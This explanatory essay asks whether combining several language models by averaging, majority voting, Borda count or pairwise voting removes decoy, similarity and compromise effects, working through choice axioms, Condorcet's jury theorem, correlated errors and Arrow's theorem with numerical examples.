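# Does combining several AI decision-makers remove their context-dependent biases?

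## Context-dependent choices and ways of combining AI judgments

A context effect is a change in choice caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of a question, the order of the options, or an added option that is worse than an existing one. Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied these effects in people for half a century, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show some of them too. Developers often put one question to several models, or to the same model several times, and combine the answers, partly in the hope that a combined answer will be less affected by context than a single one.

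Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. One costs $1.80 and scored 50 out of 100 in a blind taste test, and the other costs $2.60 and scored 70. A shopper could sensibly buy either, and she chooses the more expensive one. The shop then adds a third six-pack, which costs $1.80 and scored 40. Nobody has a reason to buy it, since the first beer costs the same and tastes better. If the shopper now switches to the $1.80 beer that scored 50, she has reversed her preference between the first two beers even though neither has changed.

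Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices of this kind, including the one between these beers. In their terms, the $1.80 beer with the score of 50 is the target, the $2.60 beer is the competitor, and the added beer is the decoy. The target matches or beats the decoy on every attribute, but the competitor does not, because it costs more than the decoy. The roles depend on which beer is added. If the third beer instead cost $3.00 and had a score of 70, the $2.60 beer would be the target.

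The students also chose among cars, restaurants, lotteries, film, and television sets. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for televisions, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Decoys that were worse than the target on its weak attribute (a cheap beer with a score of 40 or 30) added 13 points, but decoys that cost more than the target and less than the competitor (a $2.20 beer with a score of 50) added only 4, which Huber and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

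One explanation of the attraction effect is that people compare options two at a time. In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) describe a simple version in which an option earns a point for each comparison it wins. The target and competitor tie, and only the target beats the decoy, so the target wins by one point to none. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target loses its advantage. This may explain some of the failed replications in this literature, though probably not all. The effect seems to be small in shops. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues analysed 3.6 million British wine purchases and found a shift in preference of roughly 1%.

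### Three effects and two conditions

Choosers are not perfectly consistent, so theorists work with the probability that someone picks an option from a given menu. Write P(i | C) for the probability of picking option i from menu C, and let C′ be a larger menu that contains everything in C. Menu independence, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer:

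P(i | C) / P(j | C) = P(i | C′) / P(j | C′)

Regularity is a weaker condition. It requires only that adding options never makes an existing option more popular:

P(i | C′) ≤ P(i | C)

The attraction effect (also called the decoy effect or asymmetric dominance effect) is the rise in the target's share when its decoy is present. It violates regularity, and any violation of regularity also violates menu independence. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had contradicted, but the experiments with beers and televisions contradicted it five years later.

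In the similarity effect, an added option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. Suppose a listener is equally likely to choose a Beethoven symphony or a Debussy suite. When a second recording of the same symphony is added, the listener chooses each Beethoven recording a quarter of the time and Debussy half the time. The odds between Debussy and the first Beethoven recording have gone from even to two to one, so menu independence fails, but no existing option's share has risen, so regularity holds. These choices are not obviously foolish. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues give an example with exactly these shares, in which the chooser ranks all the options afresh at random each time and takes the top one. A failure of menu independence is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a failure of regularity.

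The compromise effect is the tendency to favour an option when a new addition makes it the middle one. Tversky and Simonson offered one group of people a low-end and a mid-range camera, and the group split about evenly. A second group could also choose a high-end camera. According to approximate figures in *Deviations of rational choice*, the mid-range camera kept half the choices while the low-end one fell to a quarter. Again, the odds between the original options changed, but neither option's share rose. In a stronger version of the effect, the middle option's own share rises, which does break regularity.

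Many recent experiments compare two menus of three options and never show the pair alone. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, give the example of car A ($25,000, 35 miles per gallon) and car B ($20,000, 30 miles per gallon). Adding a car at $30,000 with 40 miles per gallon puts A in the middle, while adding one at $15,000 with 25 miles per gallon puts B in the middle. This design has the advantage of keeping the number of options constant, but Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that an effect found this way is compatible with regularity.

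| Effect, and how the experiment measures it | Menu independence | Regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction: the target's share is higher with the decoy than without | broken | broken |
| Similarity: the option that resembles the newcomer loses ground to the other | broken | can hold |
| Compromise: the middle option gains ground on an extreme one | broken | can hold |
| Compromise, strong version: the middle option's own share rises | broken | broken |
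| Any of the three, from two menus of three options | broken | can hold |

In the literature, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" can mean menu independence, but it can also mean other things. Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, use it for the looser requirement that adding an option must not change which of two existing options is more popular.

### Separating a context effect from noise and from taste

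The context shift is the share choosing an option in one context minus the share choosing it in the other. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapts the decoy experiment to language models and calls the same quantity the bias score. If a model picks the target in 90% of prompts with a decoy and 70% of prompts without one, the score is 0.20.

Context effects are different from random variation. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different beer choices in different runs. A model that picks the cheap beer in 60 runs out of 100, with or without the decoy, is noisy but has a context shift of zero. A model that always picks the cheap beer also has a context shift of zero. Its preference may be a poor one, and every other model may share it, but the decoy doesn't cause it. A model shows a context effect only if adding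 the decoy changes how often it picks the cheap beer, for example from 60 runs out of 100 to 75.

The 1982 data show how easily noise can pass for context. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys gone. Setting aside the few choices of the decoy itself, 109 of 541 choices had flipped. In 69 of them the student had picked the target when the decoy was there and the competitor when it was not. In the other 40 it was the other way round, which is the opposite of what the decoy should do. Plain inconsistency would produce roughly equal numbers in both directions, so the evidence for the decoy lies in the surplus of 29. Counting every flip as a context effect would overstate it nearly fourfold. (Huber and colleagues suspected that this second test understated the effect, since some students may simply have repeated their earlier answers.)

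A test can also miss a context effect. If a model always chooses the cheapest product, a decoy meant to favour that product cannot make the model choose it more often. A shift of zero on such a pair is therefore weak evidence about what a decoy would do where the model is nearly indifferent.

A group can show a context effect that none of its members show. Suppose half of an audience always wants Beethoven and picks at random between recordings of the same symphony, while the other half always wants Debussy. Adding a second Beethoven recording produces the similarity effect from the earlier example in the audience as a whole, although no listener's odds between Debussy and the first Beethoven recording change. Katsimpokis and colleagues point to earlier work in which context effects appeared in pooled data but in none of the subgroups. Anyone who tests a group of models therefore needs to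 measure each member's context shift as well as the group's, on the same questions.

### Ways of combining answers

A panel is a set of models, or of runs of one model, that answer separately. The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines their answers into one. In the simplest panel, a single model answers the same question many times and the most common answer wins. These runs share the same training, so their answers differ only by chance. A panel can also take a vote across different models, perhaps one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose training differs too.

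Members can also supply scores, which the rule then averages. Voting and averaging can pick different winners from the same scores. If three of five models give the cheap beer 6 and the expensive one 5, while the other two give them 2 and 9, the cheap beer wins the vote by three to two, but the expensive beer wins on average score, 6.6 to 4.4. Alternatively, each member can rank all the options, and the rule can combine the rankings, for instance by awarding points for each place. A decoy that no member puts first still takes up a place in every ranking, so it can affect the count.

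Other arrangements don't keep the models separate. In a discussion, often called multi-agent debate in the technical literature, each model reads the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own answer before a final vote. In another arrangement, an additional model acts as judge, reading all the answers and then picking one or writing its own. The judge usually sees the original menu, including the decoy, as well as a new menu made up of the other models' answers in some order. It can show context effects on both menus.

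### What "removing the bias" could mean

A claim that a panel removes the bias could refer to any of four outcomes, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The panel may have less random variation, giving the same answer more often when someone repeats the question in the same context. But a majority vote can reduce this variation while widening the gap between contexts.

It may have a smaller context shift, which is closest to what most people would take the claim to mean.

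A panel of models may produce fewer reversals than a single model without having a smaller context shift. Reversals count every choice that a decoy changes, while the context shift is the net change towards the target. Suppose that across 100 pairs of products a decoy flips ten of a model's choices towards the target and ten away from it. The model has 20 reversals and a shift of zero. If the decoy flips only eight of a panel's choices, all towards the target, the panel has 8 reversals and a shift of 8 points.

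Another possibility is that the panel makes better decisions than its best single member. Testing this requires a standard for good decisions. Choices between lotteries have one, such as average payout, but choices between beers have hardly any beyond not buying the decoy. Beating the best member is also harder than beating the average member, which is the usual comparison. If four models have a context shift of 10 points and a fifth has none, averaging all five models' choice shares gives a shift of 8. That is better than the typical member but worse than using the fifth model alone.

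The direct test would be to run the 1982 decoy experiment on a panel of language models and compare the panel with its members on all four counts. No published study seems to have done this.

There is a good case for expecting panels to help. Companies train their models on different text and use different designs and tuning methods, so the models may have different weak spots. Itzhak and colleagues also found decoy shifts both towards and away from the target among the models they tested. If a decoy moves one model towards the target and another away from it, their average barely changes. Voting helps even when all the shifts are in the same direction, provided they occur on different questions. If every model would choose the competitor without a decoy, and the decoy sways each model independently on a fifth of the questions, a majority vote among three models is wrong on about 10% of the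 questions, and a majority vote among nine is wrong on about 2%.

However, the models may not err independently. If the decoy sways all nine models on the same fifth of the questions, the majority is wrong on 20% of the questions, just as a single model would be. Real panels may be closer to this case than to independence, because developers train their models on much the same public text, most of it written by people, who are open to these effects themselves. Developers also tune their models by similar methods, and Itzhak and colleagues found that such tuning often strengthened the biases they studied, although the results for decoys were mixed. In addition, every model on a panel sees the same options, including the decoy, whereas random variation affects each run separately. Researchers can measure error correlation, which is how far models go wrong on the same items beyond what their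 separate error rates would imply, but a correlation measured on exam questions might not carry over to decoys.

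## Theory: what averaging and majority voting do to a shared bias

We can calculate what a panel will do if we know how often each member picks the target with and without the decoy, and how far the members' answers depend on one another. The same decoy has very different effects under averaging and majority voting. The calculations below assume that every answer is either the target or the competitor, since few choosers pick the decoy.

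### Averaging

Let pᵢ be the probability that member i picks the target without the decoy, and qᵢ the probability with it. The member's context shift is sᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ. If the panel's output is the average of its members' probabilities, the panel's shift is

S = (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n − (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n

The group's shift is therefore the mean of the members' shifts, so adding members with the same shift does not reduce it. If every model shifts by 15 points, the average shifts by 15 points, whether the panel has eleven models or eleven hundred. A larger panel gives a steadier answer when someone repeats the question in the same context, but its answers still center on the same two values, one for each context.

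The shift disappears only if members move in opposite directions. For example, shifts of +20, −5 and −15 points average to zero. If all three models moved towards the target, by 20, 5 and 15 points, the average shift would be about 13. Averaging can never produce a shift larger than the average size of its members' shifts. This guarantee is modest, but majority voting does not provide it.

A group that picks one member at random and adopts that member's answer has the same shift as the average. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, call this rule proportionality, because a faction of seven in a group of eleven wins 7/11 of the time. They knew of no real group that strictly followed it, but used it as a baseline because it reproduces the individuals' judgments exactly at the group level.

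Most panels have to name a single winner, which can hide the decoy's effect or amplify it. Suppose the panel averages its members' probabilities and announces the option with the higher average. If the decoy raises the target's average from 0.10 to 0.25, the competitor wins with or without the decoy. If it raises the average from 0.45 to 0.60, the winner always changes from the competitor to the target.

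### Majority voting

Suppose n members vote, n is odd, and each independently picks the target with probability p. The probability that the target wins is

M(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n, so each term is the probability of exactly k votes for the target. With eleven voters, the sum runs from six votes to eleven.

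If a decoy raises each voter's probability of picking the target from 0.45 to 0.60, the target's chance of winning the vote rises from about 0.37 to 0.75, so a 15-point shift in each voter becomes a 39-point shift in the panel. If a decoy instead raises each voter's probability from 0.10 to 0.25, also 15 points, the target's chance of winning rises from about 0.0003 to 0.034, a shift of only 3 points. Larger panels widen this difference.

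| Independent voters | Each member moves from 0.45 to 0.60 | Each member moves from 0.10 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.60 (15 points) | 0.10 to 0.25 (15 points) |
| 3 | 0.43 to 0.65 (22 points) | 0.03 to 0.16 (13 points) |
| 11 | 0.37 to 0.75 (39 points) | 0.0003 to 0.034 (3 points) |
| 101 | 0.16 to 0.98 (82 points) | practically 0 both times |

Majority voting exaggerates whichever way the voters lean. If each voter's probability of choosing an option is above or below one half, the majority's probability is further from one half in the same direction. When a decoy raises the voters' probability from below one half to above it, the majority's probability therefore starts lower and ends higher than theirs, so voting enlarges the shift. When the voters' probability stays well on one side of one half, voting pushes both the starting and final values towards the same extreme, which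 reduces the shift.

Majority voting can enlarge a shift even when each voter's probability of choosing an option stays on the same side of one half. If a change in context raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.75, the probability that a majority of eleven independent voters chooses the option rises from 0.75 to 0.97, or about 21 points instead of 15. With eleven voters, voting enlarges small shifts between about 0.29 and 0.71 and shrinks them outside that range. With 101 voters, the range narrows to roughly 0.40 to 0.60, but the enlargement near the middle is about three times as strong.

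A decoy effect is easiest to detect with pairs of options that the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between, and voting does the most harm on those same pairs. A panel could therefore do badly in an experiment that uses them and still resist decoys on everyday choices where one option is clearly better.

Kerr and colleagues worked through the same problem for human groups, comparing how far irrelevant information shifts individuals and groups. They concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on group size, where the individuals' judgments start, how far the information moves them, and most of all how the group reaches its decision.

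How a group changes a shared bias depends heavily on its decision rule. Under the equiprobability rule, every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to win. In a group of eleven, both options will nearly always have a supporter when members are close to evenly split, so a bias that raises each member's probability of choosing an option from 0.45 to 0.60 raises the group's probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A bias that raises each member's probability from 0.10 to 0.25 raises the group's by almost 14 points. Majority voting with the same members does the reverse, enlarging the first shift and shrinking the second. Evidence on juries fits the majority pattern. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) links juries' resistance to biasing information to relatively extreme cases, and *Accentuation of Bias in Jury Decision-Making* reports that mock juries enlarged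 an effect of evidence order.

### Repeated runs and mixed panels

The voting formula fits especially well when a single model answers the same prompt eleven times. Each run draws its answer at random from the same probability distribution, so the runs are independent once the prompt is fixed. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) model repeated answers this way in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*. In their model, the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its expected payoff, and a single parameter sets how noisy the choice is.

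Huang and colleagues prove that when voters are noisy enough, no rule has a smaller worst-case loss than majority voting. Some noise can even help a group, because the split of the votes then shows how close the decision was. Voters who always choose the option that looks better, however slightly, may all give the same answer even when the decision is close.

Majority voting does not reliably protect the panel from a decoy, because the same menu is used in every run. As the number of runs grows, the panel's answers become more consistent and settle on the option the model chooses most often in that context. If the decoy doesn't change which option that is, a large enough vote removes the decoy's effect, but if it does, the vote turns a modest tendency into a near-certain reversal.

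Panels of different models complicate matters, because the members start from different places. Shifts that cancel in an average need not cancel in a vote. Consider three models with the same shifts as before:

| Member | Without the decoy | With the decoy | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | +20 points |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | −5 points |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −15 points |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
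| Majority vote, if the three vote independently | 0.50 | 0.56 | +6 points |

B nearly always votes for the target and C rarely does, so A's vote usually decides the outcome. The panel's decisions therefore show part of A's shift, even though the average does not move. Choosing models with opposite shifts works for averaging but less reliably for majority voting.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for the theorem:

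- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above 0.5, the probability that the majority is right rises with each increase in the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. It approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, close to 60% of the votes in a very large group will be correct, which is a majority. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, only about 40% will be correct, so the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

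The theorem is therefore of little use for choices that have no correct answer, such as those between beers. The calculations about shifts still apply to such choices, because they depend only on how often the members pick the target.

Suppose the competitor is the correct answer and the decoy raises each model's chance of picking the target to 0.60. Each model is then right with probability 0.40, which violates the competence condition even though the models are still independent. A majority vote among eleven such models is right only 25% of the time.

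The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension behind this example, between voters being independent and voters being reliable. Voters who never communicate can still be right or wrong on the same questions because they share evidence, concepts, or surroundings. A theorist can restore independence by considering only questions with the same shared circumstances, such as the same misleading witness. But some circumstances will be misleading, and in them the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For a panel of models, the menu is one of these shared circumstances, and a decoy can make it misleading.

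Dietrich and Spiekermann's later version of the theorem allows for this. It requires only that voters' competence is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

For example, suppose each model is right with probability 0.6 on 80% of questions and, because of a decoy, with probability 0.4 on the other 20%. Overall, a single model is right 56% of the time, a majority vote among eleven about 65%, and a vote among a very large number 80%. On the questions the decoy affects, accuracy falls from 40% to 25% and then to zero. The panel makes better decisions overall but is more vulnerable to the decoy, so an improvement in overall accuracy cannot show that the context effect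 has shrunk.

Majority voting also overrules the few members that resist a shared bias. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, single out cases in which most models are wrong and a minority is right, so majority voting fails by definition. They trace these cases to shared training and tuning, and to shared cues in the prompt.

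### Correlated votes and the effective number of votes

If models tend to be wrong on the same questions, a panel carries less information than its size suggests. Let each vote be 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that each vote has variance v across questions and that every pair of votes has correlation r. The variance of the average vote contains n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each equal to rv:

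Var(average) = [nv + n(n − 1)rv]/n² = v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

For m independent voters, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

m equals n when there is no correlation and 1 when the correlation is perfect. For any correlation r above zero, m approaches 1/r as the panel grows, so a thousand models with a correlation of 0.25 carry less information than four independent ones.

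In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models that classified pairs of sentences. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 effective votes and a ceiling of about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations in an e-commerce task.

The formula simplifies how real panels behave. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, point out that when members' variances differ, it should use the average covariance divided by the average variance, which generally differs from the average correlation. For the same 32 models, they estimated effective numbers of votes from about 2 to 6.5, depending on the task and on what they asked the effective votes to match. It is therefore safer to treat an effective number of votes as a rough measure of redundancy than as a literal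 headcount.

A cleverer way of combining the answers may not help much either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, imagine that each model has a hidden score on each question. Part of the score is common to all models and part is the model's own, and the model errs if the score falls below a threshold. If ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and e is each model's error rate, the error of an infinitely large panel is

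Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With e = 0.20 and ρ = 0.5, the floor is about 12%. Under the model's assumptions, no way of combining the answers can go below it. The remaining errors come from questions on which the common part is so unfavourable that each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

It's tempting to conclude that correlation always makes a panel more biased. For context shifts, this is wrong. The same formula works if we replace "errs" with "picks the target" and the panel takes a majority vote. Consider an infinitely large panel in which ρ is again 0.5:

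| Each member's move | Panel's shift, independent voters | Panel's shift, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 100 points | 21 points |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 0 points | about 14 points |

Majority voting enlarges or suppresses a shared shift less when the models' votes are correlated. If the models always agree, the panel has the same shift as a single model. If votes in real panels are strongly correlated, voting may do less harm near indifference, and less good elsewhere, than the calculation for independent votes implies.

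### Why correlated errors do not prove a shared decoy shift

Error correlation and a shared context shift are separate quantities, and either can be present without the other.

The correlation between models' errors does not measure how much context shifts their choices. A panel whose members all fail the same difficult questions, with or without a decoy, has perfectly correlated errors but no context shift. Now suppose eleven models answer independently within each context, so their errors are uncorrelated there, but the decoy raises each model's probability of choosing the option it favors from 0.45 to 0.60. The models share a shift of 15 percentage points, which majority voting increases to 39 points.

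Even mixing the two contexts barely reveals the second panel's shared bias. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of questions with and without the decoy and correlates the models' choices of the target. The covariance caused by the decoy is 0.075² ≈ 0.006 and the variance is about 0.25, so the correlation is only about 0.02. The formula then gives nine effective votes for the eleven models, which is close to ideal, even though the decoy moves the panel's decision by 39 points.

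Correlation misses the shift because it measures how models vary around their own averages. A decoy that pushes every model equally on every question changes those averages, which the calculation subtracts. Li and colleagues similarly split a panel's squared error into the average displacement from human judgments and the variation across questions. They caution that their measure of shared variation does not capture statistical bias.

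Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. He repeated the analysis with three versions of the prompt and found about two effective votes each time. This is good evidence that the models keep making mistakes on the same items when the wording changes. It doesn't show whether changing the wording moved their answers in the same direction. Testing that would require subtracting each model's answers under one version from its answers under another.

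Correlated errors are still some reason to suspect a shared shift, since common training data could produce both. But testing for a shared shift requires measuring each model's shift over repeated runs of the same questions. If most shifts have the same sign, averaging will leave much of the effect in place. Predicting the effect of voting also requires each model's starting probability on each question and how correlated the models' answers are within each context.

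The test takes a lot of data. With 20 runs per version and a model near indifference, the measured shift on one question has a standard error of about 16 points, as large as the shift in the examples here. The experimenter could therefore learn little from individual questions, and even models with identical underlying shifts could appear to move on different questions.

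## Theory: voting rules that create context effects of their own

A panel can show a decoy effect even if the decoy does not change any member's preferences. With two options, almost all common voting rules are equivalent to a majority vote. With three or more, different rules can pick different winners, and under some of them an option that nobody wants can determine which of the others wins.

### A decoy in a Borda count

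In the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, each member ranks all the options, and an option earns points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1, and last place 0.

Suppose five models rank two beers, A and B. Three rank A first and two rank B first, so A wins 3 points to 2. The shop then adds beer D, which every model ranks below B.

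| Ranking, best first | Models | Points for A | Points for B | Points for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, D, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although no model has changed how it ranks A and B. D is a decoy for B, since all five models rank it below B and two of them rank it above A.

On each ballot, the Borda count gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. B beats D on five ballots and A beats D on three, so adding D raises B's score by two points more than A's. In general, the target gains one point on the competitor for each member who ranks the decoy above the competitor. Rath and colleagues' simple model of a single chooser works the same way, with attributes in place of ballots.

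More decoys make the problem worse. If all of B's supporters rank m decoys between B and A, and all of A's supporters rank the decoys last, B wins whenever its supporters make up more than 1/(m + 2) of the panel. That threshold is a half with no decoys, a third with one and a tenth with eight.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends this kind of sensitivity because the position of a third option is evidence of how strongly a voter feels about the other two. A voter who ranks the third option between them probably has a stronger preference between them than one who ranks it above or below both. Maskin's proof assumes that an observer has no reason to treat the three options differently before seeing the rankings. That assumption fails when a seller designs D to fall just below B, and the two models that rank D above A may then have only a weak preference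 between A and B.

### A near-copy in a plurality vote

In a plurality vote, each member names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Beer D has no effect here because no model ranks it first, so A still wins by three votes to two.

Plurality has a different weakness because a near-copy of the leading option can split its votes. Suppose four of ten models vote for A and six for B. If the shop then adds a near-copy of B and the six votes split evenly between the two, A wins with four votes. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes the similarity effect among shoppers in much the same way.

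The panel's choice violates regularity, because adding an option raised A's chance of winning from 0 to 1. The violation comes from turning the vote shares into a single winner. The shares themselves satisfy regularity, since A stays at 40% and B falls from 60% to 30%.

Maskin gives a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump first and Kasich second, 35% rank Kasich first and Trump second, and 25% rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump last. Trump wins the plurality vote even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. A runoff between the top two does not always prevent this outcome. If Rubio's group has 35% of the voters and Kasich's has 25%, Kasich is eliminated in the first round and Trump beats Rubio in the second.

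Under a Borda count, adding the near-copy of B would not make A win. If A's four supporters split evenly over which version of B is better, A gets 8 points and each version of B gets 11. Zavist and Tideman described a voting rule that is completely independent of such near-copies, or "clones". Panels that answer in free text face a similar problem, because two wordings of one answer can split its votes unless someone merges them before counting.

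### What averaging guarantees

Averaging the members' choice probabilities cannot create a breach of regularity. Let Pᵢ be member i's choice probabilities and C′, as before, a larger menu that contains C. If every member satisfies regularity, then

Pᵢ(x | C′) ≤ Pᵢ(x | C) for every member i, and therefore

(1/n) Σ Pᵢ(x | C′) ≤ (1/n) Σ Pᵢ(x | C)

The same holds if members have different weights, as long as the weights do not change with the menu. So if the average violates regularity, at least one member must violate it too. This inference does not hold for Borda or plurality voting.

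Menu independence has no such protection, as the audience for Beethoven and Debussy showed. The group's preference can even reverse, as it does here, where D takes half of the first member's choices and none of the second's:

| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | A 0.75, B 0.25 | A 0.375, B 0.125, D 0.50 |
| Member 2 | A 0.30, B 0.70 | A 0.30, B 0.70, D 0 |
| Average | A 0.525, B 0.475 | A 0.3375, B 0.4125, D 0.25 |

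Adding D leaves the first member's odds between A and B at 3 to 1 and the second's at 3 to 7. But D draws its support from the first member, who prefers A, so the average switches from favouring A to favouring B. The average probabilities of A and B both fall, which is consistent with regularity.

The guarantee applies to a panel that adopts a randomly chosen member's answer. If the panel instead picks the option with the highest average, adding D changes the winner from A to B, so B's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1.

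### Arrow's theorem and two kinds of independence

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about all rules of this type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives it in its modern form. If there are more than two options, no procedure for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
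- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

The last condition is Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns changes in voters' rankings when the menu stays the same. Maskin shows how the Borda count violates it, using 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. Suppose 45% of voters rank the candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. Per hundred voters, x gets 245 points and y gets 210, so x wins. If the 45% instead rank the candidates x, y, z, then y gets 255 points and wins, even though the candidates are the same and no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

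Menu independence instead holds preferences fixed and changes what is on offer. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a panel could rank a shop's whole catalogue once by Borda count, then buy the highest-ranked beer in stock. Stocking D cannot change the order of A and B, so the choice between them does not depend on the menu. But that order depends partly on the members' opinions of D, so Arrow's condition fails.

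Suppose one model on a panel decides whenever there are two options and another decides whenever there are three. Within each menu, the group ranks A and B as the deciding model does, so Arrow's independence condition holds, although his ban on dictators does not. Adding D can still change the choice from A to B, because it changes which model decides.

Writers often confuse the two conditions, and Arrow may have been the first. He motivated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is natural to assume the menu shrinks in this story while everyone's preferences stay the same, so the example seems not to illustrate his condition. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, and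 Bordes and Tideman took the opposite view in 1991. The page *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* on Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, confuses the two by defining the condition in terms of adding a new candidate and then citing Arrow's theorem.

Maskin connects the two by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. This works for the Borda count because an option at the bottom of every ballot gives each of its rivals the same number of extra points. Under this treatment, all five models rank D last before it is on the shelf, and adding it is equivalent to two models moving it above A.

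Arrow's theorem therefore leaves a panel at least two ways to avoid a decoy effect. The panel can give up the guarantee of a complete ranking, or its members can supply scores instead of rankings.

### Pairwise majorities and separate scores

Under pairwise majority voting, the panel votes separately on each pair of options, and an option that beats every other option wins. In the Borda example, A beats B by 3 to 2 whether or not D is present.

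When a group with an odd number of members chooses between A and B by pairwise majority vote, adding a decoy, D, that everyone ranks below the target, B, cannot change the winner as long as each member ranks A and B the same way with and without D. If a majority prefers A to B, those members also prefer A to D, because they rank B above D, so A beats both. If a majority prefers B to A, B beats both, because everyone prefers B to D. But if seeing D makes one of A's three supporters in a five-member group switch to B, the majority switches to B too.

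Pairwise voting can produce cycles. Suppose three models rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the panel eliminates the loser of each vote, the order of the votes decides the outcome. C wins if the first vote is A against B, and A wins if it is B against C. A cycle among three options requires real support for each, which a decoy lacks.

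It is harder to stop a new option from changing the winner when the menu is larger, but Electowiki notes that some pairwise methods, including the Schulze method, keep their winner when the new option falls outside the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it.

The other approach is for each model to score every option without seeing the rest, and for the panel to average the scores. Adding D then doesn't affect the scores of A and B, so it cannot change their order. It can change the winner only if D itself wins. A model can be less accurate when it scores each option separately.

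This protection disappears if the scores are relative to the menu. Electowiki likewise notes that when voters score candidates, the result is independent of added candidates only if no voter rescales their ballot to fit the candidates running. Suppose three models score A at 10, B at 6 and D at 0, while two score B at 7, D at 6 and A at 5. On the raw scores, A beats B by an average of 8 to 6.4 with or without D. But suppose each model stretches its scores so that its favourite on the menu gets 10 and its least favourite gets 0. Without D, A wins 6 to 4. With D, three models give B a 6 and two give it a 10, so B wins 7.6 to 6.

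Rescaling is useful because models may use the scale differently. If one model's scores all lie between 7 and 9 and another's run from 1 to 10, the second has more influence on the average. A developer could rescale without making a product's score depend on the other options on the menu by adjusting each model's scores according to how it scored a separate, fixed set of products.

The table compares these rules on the assumption that the added option does not alter any member's own preferences or raw scores.

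| Rule | Can a decoy for B turn a win for A into a win for B? | Can a near-copy of B turn a win for B into a win for A? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | yes | ignores everything below first place |
| Borda count | yes | no | depends on what fills the lower places |
| Pairwise majority | no | no | can produce cycles |
| Average of separate scores | no | no | members may use the scale differently |
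| Average of scores rescaled within the menu | yes | no | depends on the best and worst options present |

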